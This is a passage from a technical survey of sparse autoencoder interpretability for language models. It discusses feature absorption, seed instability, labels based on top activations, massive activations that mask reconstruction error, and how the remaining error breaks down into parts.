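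The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. If a feature doesn't fire, that is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent. In a circuit or an attribution graph, the "starts with S" feature would be missing for "short" even though x̂ contained its signal, so counting error nodes would not reveal the omission.

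### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the model's own units, training it twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so each run probably misses some meaningful ones.

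ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, so TopK, the newer rule, improves reconstruction but makes features somewhat less reproducible. The overlap in features between TopK runs also fell as k rose. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M at each of three values of k. About 64 percent of features recurred in all three runs with k = 64, 56 percent with k = 128, and only 3 percent with k = 256.

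This seems to conflict with the advice to raise L0 to about 200. But k = 256 is extreme for Pythia-70M, whose activations have only 512 dimensions, and nearly four fifths of the features were dead or almost never active. Activations in Gemma-2-2b have several times as many dimensions. Even so, an L0 high enough to prevent mixing may make features less reproducible.

An individual unstable feature seems to matter less than a stable one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs, though their standard for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Removing stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were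 active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

Together, the unstable features of one run still covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, but they divided it along different axes. This suggests that the region is a property of the model, while the label on any one of these features depends partly on the seed. Some of this variation may be avoidable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a small penalty on the SAE's weights increased the share of features common to three seeds.

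### What sparsity buys

Researchers accept these problems because without sparsity there would be little they could interpret. Any set of perpendicular directions that spans the activation space, even a random one, reconstructs every activation perfectly. Requiring that only a few features be active at once rules out most of these sets, and in practice many of the remaining features respond to something a person can name.

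Sparsity is not sufficient either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. Such a dictionary would have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error but would explain nothing.

In real dictionaries, adding features and letting more of them fire at once both reduce the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK dictionaries for GPT-4 and estimated that the part of the error that does not shrink as the dictionary grows is about 20 percent of the variance with 32 active features and still about 18 percent with 128. In GPT-2, allowing fewer active features made features easier to describe with simple patterns of tokens. Allowing more made them better at detecting known concepts, until the number of active features approached the number of dimensions in the model's activations.

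*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction have more useful features. It scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. One measure, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept. Another, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language.

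Better reconstruction didn't reliably go with better scores on the other measures. BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction at an L0 below 100. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups can reconstruct the activation alone. They reconstructed activations somewhat less well, but in the usual L0 range they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. Lower L0 values often helped people interpret features, while higher values reduced absorption and improved reconstruction, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. That is below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favor.

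Some of this evidence is now weaker, because Matryoshka SAEs had led on two measures that Chanin (2026) concluded researchers should stop using. He reached this conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the benchmark he had helped create. Both measures test whether removing a few features erases one concept from a classifier and leaves others intact. At some settings, an SAE's scores on them fell with more training. The Matryoshka advantage on RAVEL and absorption does not depend on these two measures, but Chanin did not audit the absorption score.

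The audit also found that most measures can't distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and on several measures a different variant scored best for each seed. A published improvement based on one run of each variant may therefore be due to chance.

Artificial data avoids part of this difficulty because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso again found that SAEs with good reconstruction often don't have the correct features. An SAE with a more elaborate encoder, called matching pursuit, reconstructed the data better partly by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. A smaller error ε therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has captured more of the model's computation.

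## Explanations built from strong activations only

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They label neurons the same way. This method leaves out weaker activations, so a label may rest on a few dozen passages even though the feature fires on thousands of others, mostly weakly.

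Suppose the activation of a slightly misaligned feature is 0.95 times the strength of concept A plus 0.3 times the strength of concept B. A passage with only A, at strength 8, gives an activation of 7.6, and a passage with only B, at strength 4, gives 1.2. The passages with the highest activations are all about A, so the feature gets the label "A", and nobody looks at the passages about B.

Testing the label on new text may not reveal the problem. In a common automated test, a language model writes a label and then uses it to predict the feature's activations on other passages. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) points out that an earlier version of this test mixed the passages that activated the feature most strongly with random ones. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so the test mainly checked whether the model could use the label to tell strong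 activations from zero.

### Different texts, different labels

The label can also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They used 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the most activating sentences began with dates, and in the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

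Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. They also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, which have no special role in the model. Across the four sources, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

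Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each source of text occupies its own region of activation space. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to share something. Annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction on average.

The researchers also tested the whole activation range. They sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9 percent in all four sources. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for about one pair in 60 in a single source and for almost none in all four, so some of BERT's neurons do track something consistent, although their top ten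 sentences would not reveal which neurons these are.

### Labels at lower activation levels

Explanations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more reliable than explanations of BERT's neurons, but less so when the features fire weakly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic accounts for 98 percent of tokens when the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25 percent when it is barely active.

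For a broader test, the researchers divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. One of them scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The score, out of 14, combined confidence in the label, the label's specificity, and how well it fitted the activations and the feature's effects on the output. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't even guess at a label.

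Bricken and colleagues also found that the labels fit stronger activation intervals better than weaker ones. The median understates this problem because it weights every interval equally. The lowest interval usually contains far more tokens than the highest, so a label can fit most intervals and still be wrong for much of the text on which the feature fires.

Some apparent mismatches at low activation come from faults in the test. To check a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the researchers used a simple detector for strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The detector often disagreed with the feature when the feature was weakly active. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and found that nearly all were DNA in formats the detector missed, such as "TGG AGT" with a space.

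### Concepts that features miss

A feature's top examples contain only text on which the feature fired, so they can't show where it failed to fire. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses "specificity" for how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and "sensitivity" for how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

To measure sensitivity, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to concepts that earlier work had matched with features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Only brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions came up often enough to study. The matching features did not activate on most of the relevant passages, even highly relevant ones. For example, the brain sciences feature did not activate anywhere in a passage about molecules that stop damaged nerve fibers from regrowing.

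Other features often fired where these did not, including one that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". A group of narrower features may therefore represent the concept together, which would make the label too broad for any one of them. Feature absorption could cause the same kind of gap. The researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept with features they understood.

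Ameisen and colleagues found labels that were too broad even for arithmetic, where they could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had concluded from examples in ordinary text that it represented sums ending in 5. It would not fire on 7 + 8, whose sum also ends in 5.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages on which a feature fired, including the ten on which it fired most strongly. They gave a language model these passages, but no label describing the feature, and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fired.

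The study used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages written by a language model, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Human judges compared 62 of the passages on which features failed to fire with the originals. They rated 79 percent "indistinguishable", against 83 percent for real examples, so flaws in the language model's writing probably don't explain the failures.

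About 6 percent of these well-rated features missed at least half of the text that most resembled their own examples. That is a much better result than Anthropic reported, although the models and dictionaries differ. Overly broad labels probably cause many more misses than erratic firing does.

The true rate of misses may be higher. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of the original passages, which removed 79 percent of the features in the million-feature SAEs. They also counted any activation above zero as a success, so a feature that fired at 8 on its original examples and at 0.1 on the new ones would get a perfect score.

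Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it declined with size in all seven types of SAE tested. A larger dictionary's labels are therefore less reliable guides to where its features will fire.

### Setting weak neurons to zero

If weak activations are hard to interpret, a researcher could remove them. Ameisen and colleagues did this as a baseline for their transcoders, setting every MLP neuron activation below a cutoff to zero and interpreting only the rest. Raising the cutoff left stronger activations, which were easier to interpret, but it also removed more of the MLP's output and made the original model's predictions harder to reproduce.

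Changing the cutoff trades interpretability against accuracy, but transcoders offer a better trade-off than neurons do at any cutoff.

Superposition may explain this. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. A strongly active feature can therefore consist of modest changes in many neurons, and a cutoff on neuron activations would remove much of it. A transcoder can gather those changes into one feature. So the damage from removing weak neuron activations doesn't show that weak feature activations matter.

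### Activation strength and effects on the output

In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so a weak activation has a small effect. But weak activations are common. If a feature fires at 0.5 on 900 tokens and at 8 on 100 tokens, the weak activations make up 90 percent of the cases and 36 percent of the total activation (450 out of 1,250). For the Arabic feature, most of the total activation came from Arabic text, even though the text was mixed at low activation levels.

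Bricken and colleagues also set this feature to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script both at the feature's highest activations and at about half that level, with a larger effect at the highest. This supports the label at about half the maximum activation, but that is still far above the level at which most of the tokens weren't Arabic. The researchers add that they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects in models with more layers.

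A sparse autoencoder feature's activations can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two in four models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9 percent. The researchers used a statistical test to rank features by how closely their activations were related to the model's answers. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40.3 percent, although this altered the model's activations only a quarter as much.

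They chose this example after seeing their overall results, but those results show the same pattern. For each feature, they fitted a line relating its strength at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. The slope predicts how much editing the feature should change that log-probability. The gradient gives the actual effect of a small edit, and in the median case it was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the slope, depending on the model.

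When the researchers set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while the slope did so in 17 to 35 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the slope, because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect on the output but a slope prediction near zero. This was nearly always because they never fired at the last token, the only position used to calculate the slope.

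A feature's activation can track a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two features always fire together at the same strength, and the output depends only on the second. The first feature's activation tracks the output perfectly, but editing it alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary text shows how the output varies across only those combinations of activations that occur in it. If an edit creates a combination outside that range, researchers cannot determine its effect from activations and outputs alone without further assumptions about the model.

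The difference also affects which features a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by their gradient effects and set them to zero on new prompts. This changed the output more than removing features selected by correlation, for every model and task. In three of the four models, it also changed the output more than removing features selected by the statistical test.

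Like attribution patching, the gradient estimate multiplies a feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. Removing a feature with an activation of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 changes the output by about 1, while removing one with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.1 changes it by about 0.5. Ranking these features by activation would put the one with the smaller effect first.

### Whether weak firing is interference

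Much weak firing may be interference from neighboring features, and the model may filter it out, much as it tolerates interference weights. If so, a label based on top examples describes the feature's real role better than one that also tries to cover weak activations.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second model with a different random seed and found a matching Arabic feature that was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's weak firing on other text was therefore peculiar to one model or one dictionary. But they also suggest that a feature at a slight angle to the correct direction would behave inconsistently at low activations. In the example with concepts A and B, the weak activations are a real signal about B that has been given the wrong label.

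A direct test would set all activations below a cutoff to zero across the whole dictionary and leave the strong activations and the reconstruction error unchanged. Removing the weak activations one feature at a time could miss their combined effect, as in the verb-choice example. Gradients could give a first estimate of the total effect with little compute, but the combined edit might be large enough that the ablation has to be run.

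The researcher would then look separately at the tokens where the weak activations don't fit their labels. If those activations are interference, removing them should leave the model's predictions unchanged or slightly better. If they come from misaligned features, removing them should make the model worse at predicting text about concepts the labels left out, such as B.

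## What the reconstruction error contains

A feature that fires weakly is still part of the reconstruction x̂, where a researcher can inspect it. The reconstruction error ε contains whatever the dictionary misses, which may be noise, features the dictionary has not learned, or structure that a sparse dictionary represents badly. A researcher has to know how large the error is before asking which of these it contains, and the usual measure can understate its size several hundredfold.

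### One direction can hide the error

That measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary's reconstructions are no better than using the average every time. The formula adds up squared distances in all directions, so directions in which activations vary a lot count for more than those in which they vary little.

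In many language models, most of the variance lies along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often including the first. They depend little on the text and draw attention heads toward those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much error this can hide. They separate the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, from everything else. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

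FVU(total) = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves

FVU(outside PC1) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, PC1 accounts for 99.888 percent of the variance, so 1 − w₁ is 0.00112. The SAEs' total FVU is 0.00037, so they explain 99.96 percent of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAEs miss a third of the variance outside PC1. That fraction is about 890 times the reported total FVU.

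| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen dictionaries have the lowest total FVU of the four and the Gemma dictionaries have the highest, but outside PC1 the Qwen dictionaries have the highest. The model needs PC1 to direct attention, but one number per token is enough to record it, so reconstructing it accurately is little evidence that a dictionary represents anything else well.

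Some public dictionaries avoid the problem. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every activation to the same length. For one of these dictionaries, the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones. The ratio is also close to 1 in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the public SAE collections for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B that much of the work described below uses. In Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Qwen models, the median ratio is about 99. Leaving out the largest 0.8 percent of activations lowers it to about 1.03 at the layers tested.

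### Different features for the same direction

Massive activations also distort which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a dictionary trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. It is odd that the features ranked most important were less reproducible than average.

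They trace this to the TopK rule, which limits how many features fire but not how strongly. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it by firing at strength 10. Two features can also reconstruct it if they lie 60 degrees to either side of PC1 and each fires at strength 10. Each contributes 5 along PC1, and their sideways parts, +8.7 and −8.7, cancel. Both solutions are exact and fit within a budget of 64 active features, so training doesn't favor either. A second run could also tilt its two features in a sideways direction perpendicular to the first, and their cosine similarity with the first pair would then be 0.25, below the 0.7 that counts as a match.

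The same example shows why these features look important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves a sideways component of 8.7 uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature, leaving PC1 intact, and reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. Most of the damage measured by the ablation therefore came from a disturbance that the dictionary's arrangement of features made possible.

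An L1 penalty favors the single aligned feature over the pair because the single feature's total strength is 10 and the pair's is 20. Adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones.

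A more direct remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Researchers can also keep an existing dictionary and drop the features aligned with PC1 from the ranking. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. This never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 32 percent of the time after they excluded the aligned features.

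Removing PC1 also lets SAEs use more of their active features for other directions. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in ordinary SAEs for three of the models were aligned with PC1. In Qwen, the FVU outside PC1 fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent. In the other models it fell by less than a twentieth of its value, and 11 to 28 percent of the variance outside PC1 remained unexplained. Across the whole dictionary, the share of features with a match stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations therefore explain why the error can look tiny, but they don't account for most of the error.

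### An error floor

If ε consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionaries until they stopped improving, but their formula for the error levels off as the dictionaries grow. For n features with 32 active on each token, it works out to

FVU ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second is the floor that the FVU approaches. The formula gives an FVU of about 0.36 for a million features, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features.

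The height of the floor is uncertain because it is extrapolated. Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against the computing power used for training and got a floor of 0.09, lower than the first formula gives at any realistic sparsity. In principle there need not be a floor, since an infinitely large dictionary could have no error. The fitted constant represents error that shrinks too slowly to notice at the sizes researchers can train.

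Gao and colleagues point out that unstructured noise would behave this way. Noise can point in any direction, so to rebuild it from a few features, a dictionary needs a feature close to every direction. The number of features required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding features would reduce the error too slowly for the curve to look anything but flat. But some kinds of meaningful structure would also produce a curve that looks flat, so a floor alone does not show that the remainder is noise.

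### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues tested how much of ε they could predict from the original activation x. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and 300 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

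The first predictor was a linear probe, which predicts the size of the error, ‖ε‖², from a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The probes explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in error size. Except in the first few layers, they were much more accurate than predictions from the token, the number of active features or the length of the activation.

If the error consisted of features the SAE had not learned, its size would be predictable. Suppose ε is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or at a fixed strength. A feature with strength 3 adds 9 to the squared length of ε whenever it is on, and a linear probe can detect that feature in x and add 9 to its prediction. Random noise would contain no such features to detect. But the probe could also succeed by recognizing passages that are hard to reconstruct, whatever the error there consists of. Engels and colleagues did find that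 large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones.

The second predictor was a matrix that maps x to a prediction of the whole vector ε. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in ε, and less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so the matrix was not just undoing shrinkage, which would have made them point almost exactly along x.

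Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the matrix predicts the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In an invented example, a small SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the matrix predicts half of its error, which leaves a nonlinear error of 0.15. A larger SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the matrix predicts 40 percent of its error, which also leaves 0.15. The larger SAE has reduced only the linear error, from 0.15 to 0.10.

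At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0 while the dictionaries grew by more than an order of magnitude. It fell when more features were allowed to fire. At the four other layers tested, the nonlinear error did decline somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. The evidence for a constant nonlinear error therefore comes from one middle layer in each of two related models.

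The SAE's own selection rule can create nonlinear error, even when the language model represents a feature as an ordinary direction. Suppose such a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 3, and the SAE's threshold for it is 2. The SAE outputs 0, 0 and 3, so its errors are 0, 1 and 0, and no linear function of the feature gives those errors.

Engels and colleagues suggest that ε has three ingredients:

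ε = unlearned features + dense signals + errors introduced by the SAE

They expect the first two to make up most of the linear error and the third to make up most of the nonlinear error. To test this, they treated SAE reconstructions, which are sums of known features, as if they were activations. They hid some of the features and added noise to imitate the other two parts. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced part correlated with the amounts of noise they had added, at 0.98 and 0.90 respectively. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise, so the interpretation depends on the unlearned features being arranged much like the learned ones.

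They then compared the two parts of the error by training a new SAE on each, using a Gemma 2 9B dictionary where the parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error about 59%. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Since features from the nonlinear error were nearly as interpretable, that error is unlikely to be pure noise.

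Engels and colleagues found similar evidence in the model's predictions. They replaced activations with x̂ plus only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, but an average over all predictions cannot show whether it contributes to any specific computation.

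### Rare features and dense signals

There is fairly strong evidence that some of the error consists of unlearned features. The linear part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as it should if larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones missed. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which is expected if larger models have more features.

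A dictionary trained on text about many subjects has to spread its features across them, so it should miss more of the rare features in any one subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on clinical text for the same model. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it from the activation. So some of Gemma Scope's linearly predictable error was structure that an ordinary SAE can learn when it has fewer subjects to cover.

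Dense signals, which are present on most tokens, are harder for a sparse dictionary to represent. Suppose a signal is always either +0.5 or −0.5. Leaving it out adds 0.25 to the squared error on every token. If the penalty for each active feature, λ, is 0.3, training will leave the signal out everywhere, even though it is a simple direction that a linear map could recover exactly. An SAE also needs two features to represent such a signal, one for each sign, because feature strengths cannot be negative.

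Many researchers had suspected that the dense features SAEs do learn were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model's activations. Many of them also came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, as the sign argument predicts.

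Some of these features have clear roles, such as tracking how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or promoting next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing this pair's direction made the model's predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the model's normalization fixed. This suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through normalization.

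Other dense features seem to change meaning with the context. Sun and colleagues boosted one feature of a pair while the model was writing, and had a language model judge whether the text moved toward the passages on which that feature had fired. The judge rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same document, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other documents. These features may mark whichever topic is active, which would make a fixed label misleading. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect some are blends of sparse ones.

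The SAE captured all of these dense signals, so they show only that such signals exist. The evidence that others remain in ε is indirect. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error to very large dictionaries, it leveled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would then remain however large the dictionary became. A dense signal would leave this kind of error if capturing it never improved the reconstruction enough to justify the sparsity penalty.

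### Curved structure

An SAE's features are directions in activation space, but some concepts may lie on curves or curved surfaces. Engels and colleagues mention earlier findings of circular representations in language models, and of "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that do not fit into any linear subspace.

Suppose a concept such as the month of the year lies on a circle. If a dictionary has 12 features spaced evenly around the circle and only one can fire, the average squared error is about 2.3 percent. With 24 features, it falls to 0.6 percent. If two features can fire, either dictionary reconstructs every point exactly. Representing a single circle well therefore takes only an extra active feature or some extra dictionary entries. Doubling the number of features divides the error by four on the circle, but the same improvement on a ten-dimensional surface would take about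 a thousand times as many features, so the error would appear to stop falling as the dictionary grew.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so they measured how quickly the error fell from the smaller size to the larger. It fell more slowly at layers with higher curvature. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together also predicted the results for groups of layers left out of the fit better than a layer's depth alone did.

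Six layers, three in each of two models, had SAEs of enough sizes to estimate an error floor. In each model, the floors followed the same order as the layers' curvature and intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues call this suggestive, which seems right. By chance, the orders would match in one model one time in six, and in both models one time in 36. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries were also trained less relative to their size than the smaller ones, which could by itself make the error level off.

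In language models, curvature and dimension tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension they could vary separately. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. For the error left by the largest dictionary, curvature explained 51 percent and dimension 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. This is unsurprising because the surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 features at once, which was enough for any flat surface.

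The experiment shows that curvature can produce an error that shrinks very slowly, though Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the floor would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. The evidence that curvature has this effect in Gemma depends on whether the curvature measure detects curvature there. The measure fits one flat surface to an activation's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest, then records how much more variance the wider fit leaves unexplained. Unstructured noise would also raise this number, because 30 points can spread over at most 30 directions and 200 points over many more. Noisy activations could therefore look curved.

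### Errors made by the dictionary

If the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error, choosing features better should reduce that error. Engels and colleagues tried this with gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary's directions but replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the features that best fit each activation. Using as many features on each token as the encoder had, the search lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

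This is some evidence against the idea that the encoder's mistakes cause the nonlinear error, although the search might have missed an even better combination of features that would reduce the error further. If the encoder isn't the cause, the dictionary's directions could be wrong, for example because training mixed several concepts into one feature. Choosing a different combination of those directions wouldn't fix that. The limit on how many features can fire could also be too low, which would fit the finding that nonlinear error falls as more features fire. Curved structure is another possible cause.

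In their second attempt, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the three pieces that add up to the residual stream there (the stream at layer 19 and the attention and MLP outputs in between). Each reconstruction, used separately, predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error and between 6 and 10 percent of the total error. Some of what one dictionary misses is therefore available in the features of another, but most is not. The layer's own reconstruction, x̂, predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this figure is less informative because the nonlinear error is defined as x minus x̂ minus the linear error, so it includes x̂.

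Another possibility is that ε contains information about combinations of features. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested this in OpenLLaMA-3B by predicting the error from the SAE's individual features and the products of pairs of features. The prediction reduced the error by 23 percent, but the products supplied only 4.5 percent of the correction. The rest came from adding a fixed vector for each active feature, which amounts to adjusting the dictionary's directions. That adjustment would not have helped if the directions were already the best for the SAE's features, so most of the improvement probably reflects a poorly fitted dictionary. The small contribution from products is evidence against one simple kind of nonlinear content, though a curved surface might not show up as products of pairs.

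## What happens when reconstructions replace activations

The simplest way to test how much the model depends on the reconstruction error ε is to remove it. The researcher runs the model on some text, replaces each activation x at a chosen layer with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining layers as usual, and compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model. Any difference comes from removing ε, since nothing else has changed.

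### Splice cost and KL divergence

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Splice cost is the average rise in this loss after the swap:

splice cost = loss with x̂ − loss with x

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If replacing activations with their reconstructions raises the loss by 0.1 nats, the correct token's probability falls by about 10 percent on average.

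Splice cost ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t

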